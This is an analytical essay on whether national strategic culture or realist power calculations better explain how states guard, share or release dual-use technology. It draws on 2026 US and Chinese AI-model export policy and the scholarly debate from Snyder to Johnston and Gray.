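# Does National Strategic Culture Predict How States Treat Dual-Use Technology?

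## The question and the terms it uses

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Examples include nuclear reactors, space rockets and computer chips. A state that holds such a technology can keep it within its borders, share it with chosen partners or let anyone have it. International relations scholars disagree about what determines this choice. Some explain it by strategic culture, a nation's lasting beliefs about force and security. Realists, who hold that states act mainly on power and threats, explain it by the state's position relative to its rivals.

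On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required the American company Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the step as unprecedented. China meanwhile let its companies publish their AI models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The contrast is puzzling because many outsiders think of China as the more secretive country.

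On this contrast alone, a state's position seems to explain such choices better than its national character does. American companies had the strongest models and so the most to lose from openness. Chinese models were generally behind the best American ones, and openness helped them catch up in adoption, as a Brookings discussion points out. But the United States and China differ in culture as well as position, and in how tightly the government controls its companies, so we can't separate the explanations by comparing only these two. That requires a single state before and after its position changes, or two states with different cultures in similar positions. History has examples of both, though few are clear-cut.

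### Dual-use technology

The official definitions of "dual-use" are nearly the same. The European Union's definition covers any item, including software and know-how, that has both civil and military uses, according to the EUR-Lex summary of its export rules. The American definition adds terrorist uses to the military ones, according to *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and the EAR are its Export Administration Regulations. An export control is a law or order that requires permission before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners.

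Dual-use technologies differ in how much must change before a civilian item can serve a military purpose. A reactor that generates electricity also turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which engineers can separate chemically and put in a bomb, though that takes another plant and some years of work. A rocket that puts a weather satellite into orbit needs less change. Replacing the satellite with a warhead and a heat shield and changing the flight path makes it a long-range missile. A chip may need no change at all, since the same part can run a hospital scanner or a missile's guidance system. Nuclear equipment, electronics and propulsion are all headings in the EU's control list and in the American one, as set out in the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*.

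Civilian uses make the choice hard. Nearly all states guard their warhead designs, so comparing how they treat those designs does little to explain why states differ. A government that refuses to export reactors gives up the sale, influence over the buyer and perhaps goodwill, to withhold something that most buyers want for electricity. States weigh that loss differently, and the two theories explain this in different ways.

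### Guarding, selective sharing and release

A state guards a technology when it keeps the technology in the country through secrecy, law or refusing licences. It shares selectively when it passes the technology to chosen partners. It releases the technology when it lets anyone have it, including by publishing it, selling it without restriction or letting others publish it.

Selective sharing is probably the most common of these in modern law. Under the EU's rules, exporters can ship many dual-use items to ten friendly countries, including Japan and the United States, under a standing authorisation. For most other destinations, a national authority has to license the individual exporter, sometimes for a single buyer. The group of partners can change as threats change, as when the EU removed Russia from its standing authorisations after the attack on Ukraine.

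How one scores a case depends on what exactly the state is guarding. A state may sell chips to any buyer but refuse to sell the machines that make them. AI models raise the same difficulty, because a company can let foreigners send questions to a model on its own servers, or it can hand over the model itself. American and Chinese officials drew the line in different places in 2026. The American order in June treated remote access as an export, although, as Mayer Brown notes, three Commerce Department advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. China's ministries published draft controls on 23 AI technologies in October, and these leave out remote access. They apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). So the claims that China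 lets its models out and that America keeps its models in are not quite about the same thing.

Policy can also change faster than either theory can explain. The United States went through all three treatments in 18 days. It imposed a licence requirement covering every foreigner on June 12, exempted "certain trusted partners" on June 26, and ended the controls on June 30, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Neither American strategic culture nor the American lead over China changed in that time, so neither theory can account for the swing. Both theories concern where a state's policy settles over years, so it is fair to test them only on policy that has had time to settle.

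### Strategic culture and realism

Strategic culture is a community's lasting, shared beliefs about force, threats and security, which theorists say shape its choices. The American political scientist Jack Snyder introduced the term in 1977 in a study of Soviet nuclear doctrine, when Western analysts mostly assumed that Soviet planners understood deterrence as Americans did. If such beliefs govern how states treat technology, two states in the same position but with different beliefs will treat the same technology differently, and a state will keep treating it in much the same way after its position changes. The beliefs must be lasting because, if they changed whenever circumstances did, they would explain nothing that the circumstances didn't already explain. Strategic culture is also narrower than national character. Claims that the Chinese are secretive or that Americans are open are stereotypes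 about temperament, and a scholar of strategic culture need not accept them.

Realism is the view that states act mainly on relative power and threats, whatever their culture. Realists argue that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look to its own security, and a rival's gains are a danger even when they come from trade. For technology, a realist first considers relative position, meaning whether the state leads its rivals, follows them or is level with them. The next consideration is foreign availability, meaning how easily a rival could make the same thing or get it elsewhere. Restricting exports of something a rival can easily get elsewhere loses sales and protects nothing. On this account, states with quite different cultures will behave alike in similar positions, and a state will change its policy when its position changes. Chinese commentators sometimes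 reason this way. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, analysts justify the October draft by saying that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports it as well. This is a realist argument, but it is only modest evidence of motive, because a government can always find a respectable reason for what it wants to do.

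### Explaining, predicting, and predicting better than a rival

It is easy to explain a choice once one knows what it was. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) offer five reasons that they regard as reinforcing one another, including cheaper training, the pursuit of prestige, and the wish to undercut American companies that charge for access. These reasons are sensible and may all be true, but they were listed after the outcome was known, so the outcome can't show which of them mattered. If Beijing had closed its models instead, it would have been just as easy to list reasons for that, such as cyberattacks, the Party's need for control, and an old habit of secrecy.

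Cultural explanations are especially easy to fit afterwards, because any large country has traditions that support opposing policies. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping used the phrase "open source and openness", which Webster (2026) traces to a 2017 government plan in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The speech also called for security and control, so someone could cite it to support a cultural explanation of either Chinese openness or a crackdown.

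Prediction is harder, because the forecaster has to commit before the result is known. Even then, a forecast can be too vague to be proved wrong. Webster recalls that observers have speculated since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force its AI companies to close their models. The companies were still releasing open models in August 2026. The forecast is flawed because "eventually" sets no date, so these releases do not strictly refute it.

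*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that policy analysts were warning that China might soon change its rules, because models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 were closing the gap with the leaders. This reasoning is realist: as a follower catches up, it has more to protect. China's draft controls came out about three months later, but the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that technology already public through open-source release would be exempt. An analyst who had predicted that Beijing would propose new controls on AI exports in 2026 would have been right, while one who had predicted that Beijing would stop open-weight releases that year would have been wrong under the draft's terms. Because the same realist reasoning could have led to either prediction, the theory earns credit only for the one its supporters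 wrote down.

Even a correct forecast may say nothing about which of two theories is better. Suppose a believer in strategic culture gives an 80% chance that some state will guard a new technology, and a realist, for reasons of position, also gives 80%. The state guards it. Both did better than someone who spread the chances evenly over the three treatments, and neither gained on the other. Now suppose the realist had said 20%. The outcome was four times as likely on the cultural account as on the realist one, so a reader who began undecided should now favour culture by four to one. In general,

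odds after the case = odds before the case × (probability of the outcome if culture governs ÷ probability of the outcome if position governs).

When both theories give a case the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however many such cases one collects. An American decision to guard an American lead is therefore a poor test if American culture also favours guarding. A better test is a state whose culture and position favour opposite policies.

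A third competitor, which requires no theory, is the forecast that a state will do next year what it did this year. It is usually right, because most policies last more than a year. This matters more for strategic culture than for realism, because anyone who explains policy by lasting beliefs will usually forecast continuity. In a decade with few policy changes, those forecasts will look very accurate, but they will be no better than those of someone who knew only the country's current rules.

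### Whose choice it is

Companies often make the decisions that this report has so far attributed to "China" or "the United States". Anthropic published and then withdrew its own models, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba upload their own weights. The state chooses whether to permit, restrict, order or subsidise what the company does.

An order shows a government's will most plainly, because a company may have to comply even if it objects. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the grounds for the June directive, but it shut off the two models for all its customers because the order covered every foreigner everywhere. A request shows the government's will less clearly. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI the same month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted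 partners. OpenAI complied, but it is unclear how free the company felt to refuse.

Subsidy is harder to identify. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing has worked to make training cheaper because downloadable models are difficult to charge for, and that it began by centralising control over where data centres are built. This is an opinion article, and its argument has a gap, since cheaper computing would help a company with closed models just as much. It shows a state supporting its AI industry, but it is weaker evidence of a state paying for the release of downloadable models.

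Companies also have their own reasons for publishing models, which can look like national policy. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Webster adds that Chinese start-ups have limited access to chips, which makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. American export controls are one cause of that shortage, so some of China's openness may be a side effect of those controls. Chinese companies also behave differently from one another. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, Baidu kept its models closed for some time and then began publishing the weights of some flagships, though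 any strategic culture it shares with the nation presumably had not changed.

Webster argues that the companies' releases count as the state's choice because Beijing could have stopped them, by law or otherwise, and did not, so its officials must have found the risk acceptable. That reasoning holds if the officials knew the releases were coming and had thought about them. It probably doesn't hold for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, since Webster says that model showed China was less far behind than many Chinese officials had supposed. The argument is much more convincing by the summer of 2026, when the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. Permission became explicit in October, when an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new policy and obtained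 the right to publish and license their models abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

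## What strategic culture is and whether it can be tested

The idea of strategic culture came out of American planning for nuclear war. In 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced plans for small nuclear strikes on selected targets. If war came, each side would hit a few targets, keep most of its weapons in reserve as a threat, and stop before it had destroyed the other's cities. The plan depended on Soviet leaders showing the same restraint. Snyder (1977) expressed doubt about this in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military.

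Snyder's reasons were historical, institutional and political. Soviet officers remembered the German invasion of 1941 and wrote doctrine with few civilian strategists to argue with them. Snyder thought their inherited ideas inclined them towards an offensive and pre-emptive nuclear doctrine, as Twomey (2008) recounts in *Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security*. Soviet commanders might ignore American notions of mutual restraint in a war because these conflicted with the ideas they had inherited.

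Snyder defined strategic culture as the ideas, trained emotional reactions and "patterns of habitual behavior" about nuclear strategy that a nation's strategists learn from one another. Including behaviour in the definition later caused considerable trouble. Snyder also made qualifications that a realist could mostly accept. He warned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, and that even deep-rooted beliefs could change slowly as technology did. He also thought that the temptations and constraints of a crisis might influence Soviet leaders, whatever doctrine they preferred.

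Some writers who adopted the idea were less careful. Johnston (1995) recalls in *Thinking about Strategic Culture* that, in the early 1980s, writers traced a Soviet preference for pre-emptive attack to Russia's history of expansion and autocracy, and an American tendency to crusade occasionally to the moralism of the early republic. For a time, these generalisations gave American planners an intellectual justification for refining their own strategies for fighting a nuclear war.

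### Culture as the context of behaviour

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, was another early adopter of the concept, and he later wrote the fullest defence of the early work. In *Strategic culture as context*, Gray (1999) says that strategic culture includes a community's lasting ideas, attitudes and habits of mind, and its preferred ways of operating. He argues that the people who make and carry out a strategy grew up in that culture, so it influences whatever they do. Gray writes that "Germans cannot help but be Germans", whether they are waging the war they would prefer or the one they must.

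Gray thinks that scholars of culture are more useful when they interpret what a state has done than when they predict what it will do, because many things can trigger behaviour. In the First World War, for example, Britain, a naval power by habit and preference, sent a huge army to fight on the Continent. Gray thinks British strategic culture explains why the British found this role so alien, and why many of them decided afterwards never to repeat it, but not why Britain took it on. On this view, a historian might show that France and the United States sold reactors in recognisably French and American ways, but no one could have predicted from their cultures whether either would sell.

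Gray sometimes comes close to a prediction. He expects states to perform badly at tasks that don't suit their culture, and cites the Germans and Russians in surface naval warfare. But he also notes that both countries have had chronic trouble reaching the open sea, which could explain their weak navies even if culture played no part.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, had already objected to this way of thinking in 1995. If a state's culture includes its behavior, the culture cannot explain that behavior. For example, an analyst might say that a government refuses to export rockets because it has a secretive strategic culture, then cite the refusal as evidence of the secretiveness. Scobell (2005), in *Strategic Culture and China*, sums up such reasoning as "Chinese act like this because this is how Chinese act."

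Johnston also criticised the early writers for including geography, technology, ideology and past behaviour in their definition of culture, although each of these could be a rival explanation of the same choice. Under that definition, a realist explanation of Russian policy based on Russia's exposed borders would count as a cultural one.

Gray partly conceded this, admitting that some of the early writing, including his own, might have looked "perilously tautological". He allowed that it may be better to use "culture" only for ideas and preferences and "style" for behaviour. He still thought it a mistake to study the two separately, because every strategist has a culture. He is surely right about that, but knowing an official's culture doesn't necessarily tell a forecaster what the official will decide.

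Johnston sorts this literature into generations, and Gray accepts the label "first generation" for himself. In Johnston (2023), *Caveat Emptor*, a talk in a series on deterrence, there are four, including Johnston's own work in the 1990s:

| Period | What strategic culture meant | Johnston's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s–1980s | A nation's patterns of thought and action about force | Everything counts as culture, so nothing could refute it; prone to stereotypes |
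| 1980s | Ideas that leaders draw on to make violence against an enemy look legitimate | Culture justifies the choice but does not explain it |
| 1990s | Assumptions about force that produce a ranking of strategies | Limited to grand strategy; treats culture only as a cause and never as a context |
| 2000s onwards | Shared beliefs about identity, threats and the military's role, in small states and non-state groups too | Too eclectic; still mostly about whole nations |

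### How Johnston tested China

Johnston himself defines strategic culture as the assumptions about force that people take for granted, and he leaves behaviour out of the definition. The analyst identifies these assumptions by looking for answers to three questions: how frequent conflict is in human affairs, whether disputes are zero-sum (one side can gain only what the other loses), and whether violence works. People who think that conflict is constant, disputes are zero-sum and violence works are at the militarist extreme, and people who think the opposite are at the pacifist one. The answers should lead to a ranking of strategies from most to least preferred. This ranking makes the theory testable because it can turn out to be in the wrong order, whereas the claim that a culture "values security" fits any policy.

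In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston applied this scheme to China. He asked how Chinese states could have used violence so often if traditional Chinese thought was uniquely opposed to it.

Johnston began with the Seven Military Classics, a collection that includes Sunzi's *Art of War*. These texts were the basis of China's military examinations from 1083, so generations of officials had probably absorbed them. He coded them using two techniques. In cognitive mapping, the reader lists each claim of cause and effect in a text, for example that attacking early makes the state safer, and joins the claims into a chart of which actions the author thought would lead to security. In symbolic analysis, the reader looks at loaded phrases, such as "righteous war" or "not fighting and subduing the enemy", and works out which actions they were used to justify.

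He then compared the rankings from the seven texts, and they mostly agreed. If they had not, there would have been no single strategic culture to study, so this was the first point at which the theory could have failed. In the outlook they share, conflict is a constant feature of relations between states, the enemy is a zero-sum opponent and violence is highly effective. Johnston called this outlook "parabellum", from the Latin maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It ranks attack first, defence second and accommodation last. Under a rule of flexibility, *quan bian*, a strategist should also adapt to circumstances and not tie himself to fixed moral or political limits. A weak state may therefore have to wait, or pay the enemy off, until it is strong enough to attack.

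Johnston's last step was to check the preferences in the classics against decisions. He used similar techniques to code memorials, the written advice that officials of the Ming dynasty (1368 to 1644) sent the emperor on how to deal with the Mongols on the northern frontier. If the officials had ranked the strategies differently from the classics, he would have had to conclude that the culture had little influence beyond the texts. He found the same preferences in both. The Ming tended to favour coercive strategies, despite being famous for building walls, and were readier to attack when they were strong. Johnston also found a second outlook in the texts, which he called Confucian-Mencian after Confucius and his follower Mencius. It ranks accommodation first and attack last, but he concluded that officials used it mainly to make their policies look virtuous.

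The strategic culture that Johnston found in China makes much the same predictions as realism, which is a problem for believers in strategic culture. A forecaster who relied on China's reputation for Confucian restraint would have been wrong about the Ming, while one who knew nothing about China and assumed it would act like any other power would have done quite well. Johnston suggested that many dissimilar societies may share this outlook, in which case it may affect behaviour but isn't specifically Chinese.

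The finding is also a problem for realists, because Johnston holds that China's hard-headed behaviour came from learned ideas, not from its position among rivals. Learned ideas can in principle change, and a state that had learned different ones would behave differently under the same threats. Scholars often propose Japan and Germany after 1945 as examples. A realist can reply that the Mongols were dangerous and that Ming officials would have recognised this without reading the classics. The Ming case can't settle the dispute, because both theories predict the same conduct.

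### Disputes over the evidence

Other scholars praise Johnston's rigour but dispute his coding. Esherick (1997), reviewing *Cultural Realism*, points out that Johnston counted "active defense" as a form of offence, although a footnote defines it as attacking Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory, which most people would call defence. Esherick also notes that Johnston tends to explain advice to show restraint as a response to military weakness, without considering that China's political preferences might have kept its army weak. In that case, culture would have affected strategy through the military balance, which Johnston treats as a separate cause.

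Both objections seem fair, and the first is more damaging because a different coding might have changed the result. But Esherick could make them only because Johnston had written down his definitions. Scobell, writing ten years later, thought no other work on Chinese strategic culture had met the same standard, and that other researchers could repeat Johnston's analysis fairly easily.

Other readers of the same tradition have reached partly different conclusions. Scobell thinks that both of Johnston's outlooks affect policy. In this account, Chinese leaders see the world in hard power terms but also sincerely believe that China is peaceful, so they regard nearly any use of force as defensive, which makes them readier to fight in a crisis. Stevens (2026), *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, applies Gray's view of culture to the Seven Military Classics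 and finds a strategy that is defensive overall but offensive in its tactics, with a preference for striking a sudden heavy blow and withdrawing once the enemy has learned the lesson. Stevens also cites a count by China's Academy of Military Sciences of 3,790 wars in Chinese history.

All three reject the picture of a uniquely pacific China, and their agreement is reassuring because they used different methods. But they differ on whether China prefers attack or defence, which is one of the first things a forecaster would want to know. A broader problem is that the classics are about war and don't address whether a government should sell a machine to foreigners. Someone who wants to predict technology policy from them has to add a step, for example that people who see disputes as zero-sum will also see a rival's technical gains as losses, and needs separate evidence for it.

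### Objections to the whole idea

The most influential general critique is *Culture Clash*, a 1998 article by the American realist Michael Desch. He argued that cultural variables are hard to define, and that scholars who treat each culture as unique have nothing to compare it with. He wanted them to choose cases in which realism and culture predict different outcomes. He expected culture to be at best a supplement to realism, one that might explain why a state is slow to adjust when its position changes, why some states act against their own interests, or what states do when their position leaves several courses open.

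Gray replied that the contrast between realism and culture is false, because the people who carry out realist policies have a culture too. That is true, but it doesn't answer Desch's question of whether knowing a state's culture improves forecasts of what it will do. Desch credited early writers such as Gray with clear predictions, while Johnston called their theories untestable. Both may be right, since a specific claim can be testable even when the concept behind it is too loose to test. Snyder's doubt that the Soviets would show restraint was specific enough to test, but only a nuclear war could have tested it.

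Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, criticises both Gray and Johnston. Gray says that culture surrounds all behaviour, but also that geography and other non-cultural factors can override it, which Poore considers inconsistent. Poore would resolve this by treating culture as "context all the way down". Material things such as rivers and missiles would then have no meaning apart from the culture that interprets them, and the circularity would be unavoidable. Against Johnston, he doubts that anyone can measure a culture or tell when one outlook replaces another. Poore's version is more consistent than Gray's, but it doesn't offer predictions. He acknowledges that the approach is poorly suited to competing with realism in causal explanation.

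Johnston proposes measuring strategic culture by looking for specific traces in what people write and say. These include metaphors, such as the Chinese phrase "peace genes", and favourite analogies, such as Munich for Americans or the "century of humiliation" for the Chinese, as well as claims of cause and effect that people always or never make. This method is laborious and leaves room for judgement, as the argument over "active defense" shows, but other people can check it.

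*Time to Move On* (Bloomfield, 2012) argues that most accounts of strategic culture make it too continuous and too coherent. Gray accepted that culture changes, but only slowly, and held that something a state could reshape every decade would hardly deserve the name. Yet he also wrote that a radical change in Soviet ideology in the mid to late 1980s transformed Soviet foreign policy without a matching change in American military strength. He was arguing for the power of ideas, but these ideas had changed in about five years. A realist would add that the Soviet Union's relative position had also changed, because its economy was falling behind.

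Stevens offers another explanation for change, that outside shocks make leaders rethink. The Arab-Israeli War of 1973 showed Chinese commanders that Mao's lightly armed infantry would do badly against Soviet armour, and new strategic guidelines followed in 1980. The Gulf War of 1991 led to another set in 1993. But the shocks in these examples were new threats and new weapons, which a realist would also expect to change policy.

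Bloomfield proposed that a nation's strategic culture contains competing subcultures, whose members disagree about who is a friend and who is an enemy, and therefore about what the state's geography, technology and power mean for its strategy. Policy changes when one subculture gains influence over another. Johnston's 2023 talk similarly describes three outlooks in China. In the first, a blend of Maoist struggle and Leninist fear of ideological contamination, conflict is everywhere. The second is ordinary power politics, and the third is the liberal view that countries can develop together to their mutual benefit. A Chinese official with the first outlook would presumably want to guard a new technology, while one with the third might be happy to release it.

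Seeing a state as several subcultures is more realistic than assuming it has a single culture, but it makes forecasting harder. If one subculture favours guarding a technology, another sharing it selectively and a third releasing it, one of them will fit whatever the state does. To make a forecast, the analyst has to say beforehand which group controls the decision and what would cause it to lose control.

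The remaining objection is that leaders may use culture as a slogan. Bradley Klein made this point in the 1980s, and *Refining strategic culture* (2010) revived it after two decades of neglect. Chinese defence white papers say that a tradition of valuing harmony commits China to a defensive policy. *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics* (Ford 2016) contrasts this official account with a mainly realist strategic culture based on calculations of cost and opportunity. *Revising China's Strategic Culture* (Ghiselli 2018) examined articles from a Chinese military journal between 1992 and early 2016 and found that some ancient ideas appear in modern doctrine, but described the borrowing as cherry-picking.

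Scobell argues that Chinese leaders believe their own talk of defence, and that this belief makes them more willing to fight. But governments often use speeches to excuse their actions, so speeches are an unreliable guide to a government's strategic culture.

Foreigners can also get a culture wrong. Johnston warns of "maximum difference imaging", the error of assuming another country thinks in a wholly alien way. Americans tend to credit the Chinese with unusual gifts for deception and long-term planning, and many Chinese regard Americans as bent on domination. Scobell, who has studied the images held by the Chinese, thinks leaders interpret a rival's capabilities and intentions through such images. A government might therefore withhold technology because of what it believes about its rival's culture, even if the belief is false and its own culture has little to do with the decision.

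### Culture and precision weapons

Twomey thinks the study of whole national cultures is the weakest part of this field, because simpler theories often predict the same thing. He finds work on the cultures of particular organisations, such as armies and navies, much more persuasive, because it explains narrower choices. Jeffrey Legro, for instance, used military cultures to explain why, in the Second World War, states used or avoided particular forms of warfare, such as poison gas and submarine attacks on merchant ships.

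Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the best-known cultural explanation of how states adopt a military technology, draws on both national and military culture. It compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel took up precision weapons (missiles and bombs that can find a distant target) and the sensors and computers that direct them.

The United States developed most of these weapons in the 1970s. Soviet theorists, supported by Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, were the first to argue that they would transform war, although Soviet industry had trouble making them. American strategists worked out a similar theory about a decade later. Israel used such weapons in battle with great success, notably against Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982, but its officers did not develop a theory of them until the 1990s.

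Adamsky attributes this to habits of thought. Soviet officers learned to reason from general theory and to see how the parts of a problem connect. Americans preferred to solve practical problems one at a time, often with new equipment, and Israelis prized improvisation and distrusted theory. Gray had reported a similar contrast between Russians and Americans in 1999, so Adamsky did not invent it to fit this case, but the events were already over by then.

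This is a puzzle for anyone who expects a weapon's inventor to be the first to understand it, and Adamsky's answer is plausible. But the three countries were also in different positions. The Soviet Union faced weapons it couldn't match, which gave it a strong reason to study them closely. Israel was often at war and had little time for theory. With only three countries, which differed in both culture and position, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

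Adamsky's comparison also concerns how armies adopt a technology, not whether states share it. Soviet officers were good theorists, but we can't tell from that whether Moscow would have kept precision weapons to itself, sold them to selected countries such as India, or released them widely.

### What a fair cultural forecast requires

Johnston argued in 2023 that analysts should check a proposed cause against its rivals before crediting it with an outcome. A strategic culture may be real and still fail to predict behaviour, because routines, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or an adversary's actions interfere. Scobell admits that many studies, including his own, have not shown that culture caused the behaviour they examined.

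To make a fair forecast, an analyst has to measure a state's strategic culture before the state makes its choice. Suppose a country will soon be able to build its own satellite launchers, and an analyst wants to forecast whether it will sell them. The analyst should code the country's beliefs and publish the result now, before a first sale or refusal makes one tradition or another look decisive.

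The evidence must also come from sources other than the choice itself. The country's past refusals to export rockets don't count, because they are examples of the behaviour that the culture is supposed to explain. Staff-college textbooks, examination syllabuses and private minutes are better evidence than official speeches, which governments write to justify policy. It also matters whose beliefs the sources record. Scobell complains that Johnston defines strategic culture without specifying who holds it, and decisions about technology may fall to trade officials or company directors who have never read a military classic. Ideally, two people would code the sources separately, without knowing the country's export record.

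Finally, the analyst has to say what would prove the forecast wrong. Almost any behavior would fit the forecast "This country will be cautious with its rockets," but a single sale could disprove "This country will not sell a complete launcher to any state outside its alliances in the first ten years." The analyst should also state what a realist would predict from the country's position, so that readers can see whether the two forecasts differ.

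Nobody made forecasts like this about silk or reactors. For past cases, the nearest substitute is to use texts written before the decision, when nobody could have known how it would turn out. The analyst should choose these texts by a rule, as Johnston did when he used the examination syllabus, rather than look for passages that fit.

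## What realism predicts, and how the cases are scored

A state's position is usually easier to observe than its beliefs. For example, a historian can more easily find out which countries had working reactors in 1955 than what their ministers assumed about force. That helps realists make predictions, but they still need to explain why a state would turn down a profitable sale.

### Relative gains

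Realists argue that states care how much they gain compared with their rivals. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco made this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a critique of scholars who thought that international institutions could help self-interested states cooperate. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco says that a state will refuse or limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. If selling a machine tool were worth 3 to the seller and 5 to the buyer, a government that looked only at its own income would sell. A government that behaved as Grieco describes would refuse if the buyer were a rival, because the sale would leave it 2 further behind.

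A state that leads in a technology should therefore guard it, because releasing it would give its rivals something they lack. A follower loses little by releasing it, since the states it fears most already have the technology or something better. It may even gain users and take customers from the leader. Two states at the same level lose little to each other by release, but they might arm a third state that neither wants armed, so realists would expect both to guard the technology from outsiders.

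A state's position can differ from one technology to another. If a country leads in rockets but lags in chips, a realist expects it to guard its rocket technology and be relaxed about its chips. That pattern would be hard for a cultural account to explain, unless the culture gives some reason to treat the two differently.

The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, shows that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors. Refusing a deal can stop a single rival from pulling ahead, but a state that refuses one of five competitors may fall behind the other four, who go on trading. So the realist prediction of guarding should be firmest in a two-sided contest such as the Cold War, and weaker where several countries compete to supply the same thing.

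### Why a leader might share

Realists can also explain why leaders sometimes hand over valuable technology, for example to arm an ally. Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, argue that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them because trade affects security as well as income. The seller benefits when an ally grows stronger but is less secure when an enemy does.

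A leader may also want to make a client dependent on it. A country that buys its reactors abroad may need the seller's fuel and spare parts for decades, and the seller can threaten to withhold them. The United States had this kind of leverage over Japan before the Second World War, when it supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and used it in the 1941 embargo.

The third reason is to undercut another supplier. If a customer will buy from a rival anyway, refusing the sale gives the rival the money and the influence. A realist therefore expects a leader to share when foreign availability is high, even if the buyer is not a friend.

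These reasons are sensible, but they make realism harder to test, because almost any case fits the claim that leaders guard technology unless they have a reason to share it. A realist forecast of selective sharing should therefore specify the likely partners and the reason in advance.

### Which technologies are worth guarding

Even a cautious government can't guard everything its companies make. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a way to identify the technologies that need attention from the top of a government. They multiply three factors:

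strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization.

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making a decision, such as the damage to national security when a company sells an engine to an enemy. Nationalization is the extent to which the externality helps or harms one nation and not its rivals. Because the factors are multiplied, a technology that scores zero on one of them scores zero overall. The M240 machine gun matters a lot to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy machine guns, so it is not strategic. Basic science publications have large benefits, but they score low on nationalization because rivals can read them too.

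Ding and Dafoe describe three ways such externalities arise. In some industries, such as aircraft engines, early success makes it hard for others to catch up. Some technologies, such as railways in the nineteenth century, improve many other industries, so no single company captures the full benefit. Some goods come from so few suppliers that a buyer risks being cut off, as Germany was in the First World War from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. Computer chips have had all three features.

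These features can pull policy in opposite directions. American companies had about half the world market for chip-making machines when Ding and Dafoe wrote, so Washington could use China's dependence on them as leverage. But the companies also needed foreign sales to stay ahead, and controls might shift those sales to European and Japanese competitors. A realist could argue for or against controls, so the forecast depends on how quickly other suppliers could replace the American ones.

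The formula describes what governments should pay attention to, which isn't always what they notice. In the late 1980s, American officials worried about Japan's technological rise and published long lists of critical technologies. One measure showed a high-tech trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988, but it covered everything that high-tech industries sold, including scales and cash registers. Counting only high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion. In 1986 the government negotiated limits on imports of machine tools as a whole, including standard models that many countries made. Yet it overlooked its dependence on a single American maker of the rayon fibres used in missiles and rockets until that company announced in 1988 that it was closing.

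A forecaster who had worked out America's real position could have mispredicted its policy, because officials were acting on a different view of it. The forecaster could instead use the position as officials saw it, but then their beliefs would be part of the explanation, and the forecast would no longer be purely realist.

### Showing a technology without sharing it

States decide separately whether to reveal a technology and whether to share it. The security scholars Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study military capabilities that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an enemy learns of them. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because the Soviets might respond, for example by making their submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States needed years to recover some of this ability.

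Keeping a weapon secret prevents it from deterring anyone. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when others could duplicate it and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. The first condition is close to foreign availability, because there is less point in hiding what a rival may soon have.

Green and Long's earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives one example of a state concealing a capability and one of a state revealing it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so, as Green and Long explain, concealment was the obvious choice. In 1983, after the Soviets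 shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The ability was not unique, and changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets. The disclosure also exposed Soviet lies about the attack.

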